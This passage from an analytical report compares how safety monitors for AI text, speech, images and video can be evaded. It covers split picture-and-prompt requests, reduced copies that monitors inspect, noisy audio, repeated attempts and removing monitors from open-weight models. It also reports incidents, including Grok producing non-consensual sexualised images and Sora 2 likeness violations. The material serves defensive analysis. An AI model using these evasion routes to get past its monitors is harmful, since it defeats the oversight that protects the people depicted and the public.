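Some benchmarks leave out disputed or difficult items. Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe clip only if a human reviewer found it a clear violation. *OutSafe-Bench* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covered text, images, audio and video under the same nine categories of risk, but excluded images that AI models failed to describe accurately. It also scored the risk in the models' written outputs instead of measuring a monitor's errors. Removing such items makes labels more reliable, but it can also make a medium seem easier to monitor than it is in practice.

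The evidence therefore doesn't show that monitors make more errors in audio, images or video than in text. According to OpenAI's unpublished figures, two of its own monitors perform about equally well on one policy. In the open tests of a single monitor, results differ more between test sets for the same medium than average results differ between media.

Researchers could settle this question by expressing the same violations and harmless material in each medium, having people label every version separately, and comparing the monitors' recall at a fixed false-positive rate. VoxSafeBench already contains matched written and spoken requests, but Wang and colleagues used them to test voice assistants, not output monitors.

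## How can monitors be evaded in each medium?

Even if monitors made equally many errors in every medium, they could still fail in different ways. Someone who wants a forbidden output only has to find a kind of harm that the monitor misses, and the likely candidates depend on the medium:

| Weakness | Text | Speech | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads something other than what the person perceives | Disguised wording | A transcript without tone or background sound | A small or unfinished copy | A few sampled frames, often without sound |
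| The harm is spread over parts that look harmless | A request split into separate questions | A voice and words that are each permitted | An uploaded photograph and an editing request | A starting picture and a prompt, or frames in a harmful order |
| The harm depends on context, identity or consent | Facts about a private person | A cloned voice | An edited photograph of a real person | An invented event involving a real person |
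| The signal is poor | Rarely a problem | Noise, echo and interruptions | Blurred uploads | Blurred or compressed uploads |

Repeated attempts and removal of the monitor are problems in every medium.

### When the monitor reads less than the person perceives

A text monitor reads the same words as the user, so it fails mainly by misinterpreting them. In other media, the monitor often works from a reduced copy because processing the original would take too much computing. The copy probably differs most from the original in video. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that video moderators can miss harm a viewer would see, and that they catch sexual content far more often than violence or crime.

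When a monitor receives only part of an audio or video output, a service can make evasion harder by giving it more of the original, such as the sound or extra frames. This doesn't help with disguised text, because the monitor already has every word of the answer. The monitor instead needs either the user's request, which may show how to decode the text, or a better model.

### When a picture and a prompt are harmful only together

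Many video generators accept a starting picture and a written prompt. *SafeGen-Bench* gives the example of a photograph of two presidential candidates and an instruction to make them hug. Neither the photograph nor the instruction is harmful alone, but together they produce a realistic video of something that never happened.

Separate filters can't solve this problem, however accurate they are. Suppose a service blocks a request if the picture's risk score s reaches a threshold σ, or if the prompt's risk score q reaches a threshold τ. The service wants to let users zoom out from the candidates' photograph, so it needs

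s(candidates) < σ

It also wants to let users animate a photograph of two friends hugging, so it needs

q(hug) < τ

The request to make the candidates hug then also passes, because both of its scores are below their thresholds. To block it without blocking the other two requests, the service has to assess the picture and the prompt together.

The benchmark contains 392 pairs of pictures and prompts in ten categories of harm. Llama Guard, a text monitor from Meta, checked the prompts, and LlavaGuard checked the pictures. The monitors failed about 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories.

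That figure probably overstates the role of combinations. Some of the prompts explicitly describe the harm, such as one person stabbing another, and a better text filter could catch those. The researchers also looked for starting images with nothing malicious in them, so the image filter had little to detect.

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, built a detector that does read the two together. It turns the picture and the prompt into lists of numbers and lets each influence how the network interprets the other. It then compares the combined result with 200 unsafe concepts, such as "shooting". The table shows its accuracy beside that of a large general model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and a pair of separate text and image detectors:

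| Detector | Overall | Both parts unsafe | Only the prompt unsafe | Only the picture unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | 97.6% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Separate text and image detectors | 91.9% | 99% | 99% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.1% | 95% | 95% | 84% |

Most of ConceptGuard's lead comes from the last column, where it is better at detecting an unsafe image paired with a harmless prompt. Every unsafe pair in the test has at least one part that is unsafe on its own, so good separate filters for images and text could in principle catch them all. The test therefore can't show whether ConceptGuard would detect the candidates' hug. If half the pairs were harmless and every error was a false alarm, an accuracy of 97.6% would mean a false-positive rate of almost 5%.

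Instead of blocking a flagged request, ConceptGuard can also change it by weakening the unsafe concepts in the prompt and editing the picture. On 100 unsafe requests, this reduced the share of harmful videos from 90% to 10%. When Ma and colleagues suppressed concepts that did not match the request, the share still fell to between 60% and 68%. Some of the reduction therefore comes from disturbing the request, whichever concepts are suppressed, and this would be a drawback for users whose requests are harmless.

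An output monitor has an advantage over any input filter when a video is generated from a picture and a prompt, because the finished video already combines the two. If the video shows a stabbing, the monitor can detect it. A fake video of candidates hugging is harder to detect because it looks like any other hug. It is harmful because of who the people are and because they never hugged.

### Sexualised images of real people made with Grok

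Consent is even harder than identity to judge from a picture. A swimwear photograph that someone posed for can look as ordinary as one that a stranger made by altering another person's photograph.

xAI's chatbot Grok became the best-known case. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes how xAI merged its image-editing tools into the social network X in December 2025. Anyone with an account could then alter a picture there. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

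Elon Musk, who owns xAI, replied that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. He said Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that xAI fixes the fault immediately if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produces something unexpected. xAI also limited image generation to paying users.

On 14 January X announced further restrictions. According to a company statement quoted by DW, X had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and had blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, welcomed the change but continued the formal investigation it had opened two days earlier.

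A week after the restrictions, Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that the non-profit AI Forensics could still get Grok to produce sexualised images of people. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine of the agency's reporters gave Grok prompts about people who had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and for 29 of 43 (67%) five days later. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance.

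### Which part of Grok's protection failed?

xAI's policies permitted much of this. The company had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the summer of 2025, and Siddiqui and colleagues report that it rolled back guardrails on sexual material. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. The Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make revealing images of real people in the Grok app after the January announcement. X had promised to block such images only where they were illegal, so these don't show that a monitor failed.

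Other safeguards were missing. For most of 2025 xAI's safety team had two or three people, according to two people who spoke to the newspaper, while rivals had dozens on similar teams. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the three annual risk reports that European law has required X to produce. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". This conclusion is based on public evidence, and regulators have not yet ruled on it.

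The clearest failure of an existing check was on X, which usually found child sexual abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known images. That method doesn't work on newly edited photographs.

Reuters' test is harder to classify. The reporters told Grok that the subjects had not consented, and in 31 of the 45 successful first-round prompts they said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. The difficulty of seeing consent in a picture therefore can't explain the result. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so existing methods could have prevented these images. But a refusal comes before any image exists, so the comparison provides little evidence about output monitors. The reports also don't establish whether an output monitor checked Grok's images and missed the violations, or whether none was running.

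Rules like X's are also difficult for an output monitor to apply. Musk said that Grok's adult setting in the United States allows some nudity of "imaginary adult humans". A realistic picture of an imaginary person can look just like a picture of a real one, so a monitor that receives only the finished image can't reliably distinguish them. It also needs information about whether the user uploaded a photograph or named someone. If the rule differs between countries, the monitor needs the user's location too.

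xAI has since advertised jobs in safety, including one that involves building models to detect violating content. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still available on the platform. Hosting is a separate problem from generation, because a company can stop making new images and still fail to remove old ones.

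By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. It has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X had by then fixed a different fault, which let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography. Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

### Real people in Sora 2 videos

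The disputes over OpenAI's Sora 2 in October 2025 also had more than one cause. OpenAI required living people to opt in before users could put them in videos, but it allowed videos of historical figures. Some users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI said that it had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures, and that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same treatment. The original policy permitted such videos, so a monitor that let them through was applying the policy correctly.

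By contrast, the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in Sora 2 videos although he had not opted in, which broke OpenAI's own rule. In a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails, but did not specify whether an input filter or the output monitor had failed.

The error rates in the Sora 2 system card cover real people's likenesses only in sexual content, so they don't show how well the monitor catches a harmless-looking video of an actor who never agreed to appear. That case is harder because the monitor has to recognise the person and determine whether they opted in.

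### Noise, echo and interruptions

Poor input audio can make a model behave less safely before its output monitor has anything to check. In 2024 OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o behaved less safely when the user's audio was low quality or contained background noise or echoes. It reported a similar effect from interruptions, deliberate or not, while the model was speaking.

These observations concern the model's behaviour. An output monitor can take the generated sound directly from the model, so noise in the user's room doesn't affect that sound. But if the model refuses fewer harmful requests, more violations reach the monitor, and at the same recall the monitor will miss more of them. A monitor that also checks the user's words could misinterpret a noisy request too.

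OpenAI's main tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they used synthesised speech, which OpenAI acknowledged may leave out the tones of voice, background noise and overlapping speakers that occur in real use. A separate test found no difference in safety behaviour across 27 varied English voices. That is reassuring about accents, but those recordings were also synthetic. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-Live are closer to ordinary conditions because they included recordings from real users.

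Typed text has no real equivalent of an echo in audio. Poor picture or video quality mostly affects the input filter, because users may upload blurred photographs, while the generator's output is clean. Detectors that judge unfinished images are an exception, because they must handle noise that the generator has not yet removed.

### Repeated attempts

In every medium, as with live video, a new attempt is another chance for the monitor to make a mistake. If each attempt has a probability m of getting through and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

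1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

ChatGPT Images 2.5 would have shown an unsafe image for 1.09% of adversarial prompts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 20% of the time if attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't, because some prompts almost never work and others work often, so this is only a rough illustration.

The media differ in how much an attacker gains from evading a monitor once. One sexual image of a real person does its full harm as soon as somebody shares it, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon usually needs many correct answers from a text model. An image service therefore has more reason than a text service to limit an account after the first few blocked requests, before another attempt succeeds.

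### Models whose monitors can be removed

All of these weaknesses apply only when the monitor is running. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and they can leave out the output monitor because it is separate software. This applies equally to text, speech, images and video, and to watermarks added after generation.

People who download a model get only the safeguards built into it, and further training can weaken those too. One such safeguard is filtering harmful material out of the training data, as OpenAI does with sexual images and child sexual abuse material for its image generators. But the company says that most effective testing and mitigation happens after this first stage of training, because filtering can't deal with harm that depends on context. For example, a model trained only on lawful photographs could still learn to put a real person's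 face on another body.

*SafeGen-Bench* provides some indirect evidence of the difference. Its developers gave the same pictures and prompts to three open video generators and to two commercial ones, whose services block some requests. GPT-4o then judged how unsafe the videos were, and another model judged how well they followed the prompt:

| Generator | Access | Unsafety (lower is safer) | Quality (higher is better) |
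|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | Open | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | Open | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | Open | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling | Commercial | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | Commercial | 17.1 | 46.9 |

Both commercial systems were safer than all three open ones. Runway's low score partly reflects its weakness as a generator, since it also had the lowest quality, and a model that can't follow instructions can't produce the harmful content they ask for. Kling is better evidence that safeguards help, because it followed prompts better than I2VGen-XL and still produced safer videos. All five models are now old, and the test did not compare any of them with and without a monitor, which would have measured the monitor's effect directly.

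After someone removes a monitor, the remaining checks are those run by services where the output might be shared. Social networks can check images and videos on upload, although X's experience shows that matching known images is not enough. Harmful text may never reach such a service, because a person who wants instructions can read them on the computer that generated them.

### More exposed or only less tested?

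Speech, images and video are arguably more exposed than text because they contain more kinds of information that a monitor can miss, such as tone, identity, motion and the order of events. Users can also combine an upload with a prompt, and they often need only one harmful result. Some of these gaps come from the monitor's design, regardless of how much testing has been done. Filters that check each part separately can't recognise a harmful combination of acceptable parts, and a monitor that keeps only the worst frame's score can't detect when the order of frames makes a video harmful.

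However, text monitors may look stronger because their developers have published far more tests. Anthropic's text monitors, for example, have faced more than a million queries from paid testers, while OpenAI had only anecdotes about GPT-4o's problems with noisy audio. Three competing systems refused the prompts that Grok accepted, so the Grok case doesn't show that images are inherently harder to protect.

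These views are compatible, and a shortage of tests doesn't show that monitors are reliable, because untested monitors may have undiscovered weaknesses. The known gaps in other media mostly come from the monitor's design, which often handles each frame, transcript or prompt separately. A monitor that judges them together could close several of those gaps, but it would still need outside information to determine whether a real person had agreed to appear.
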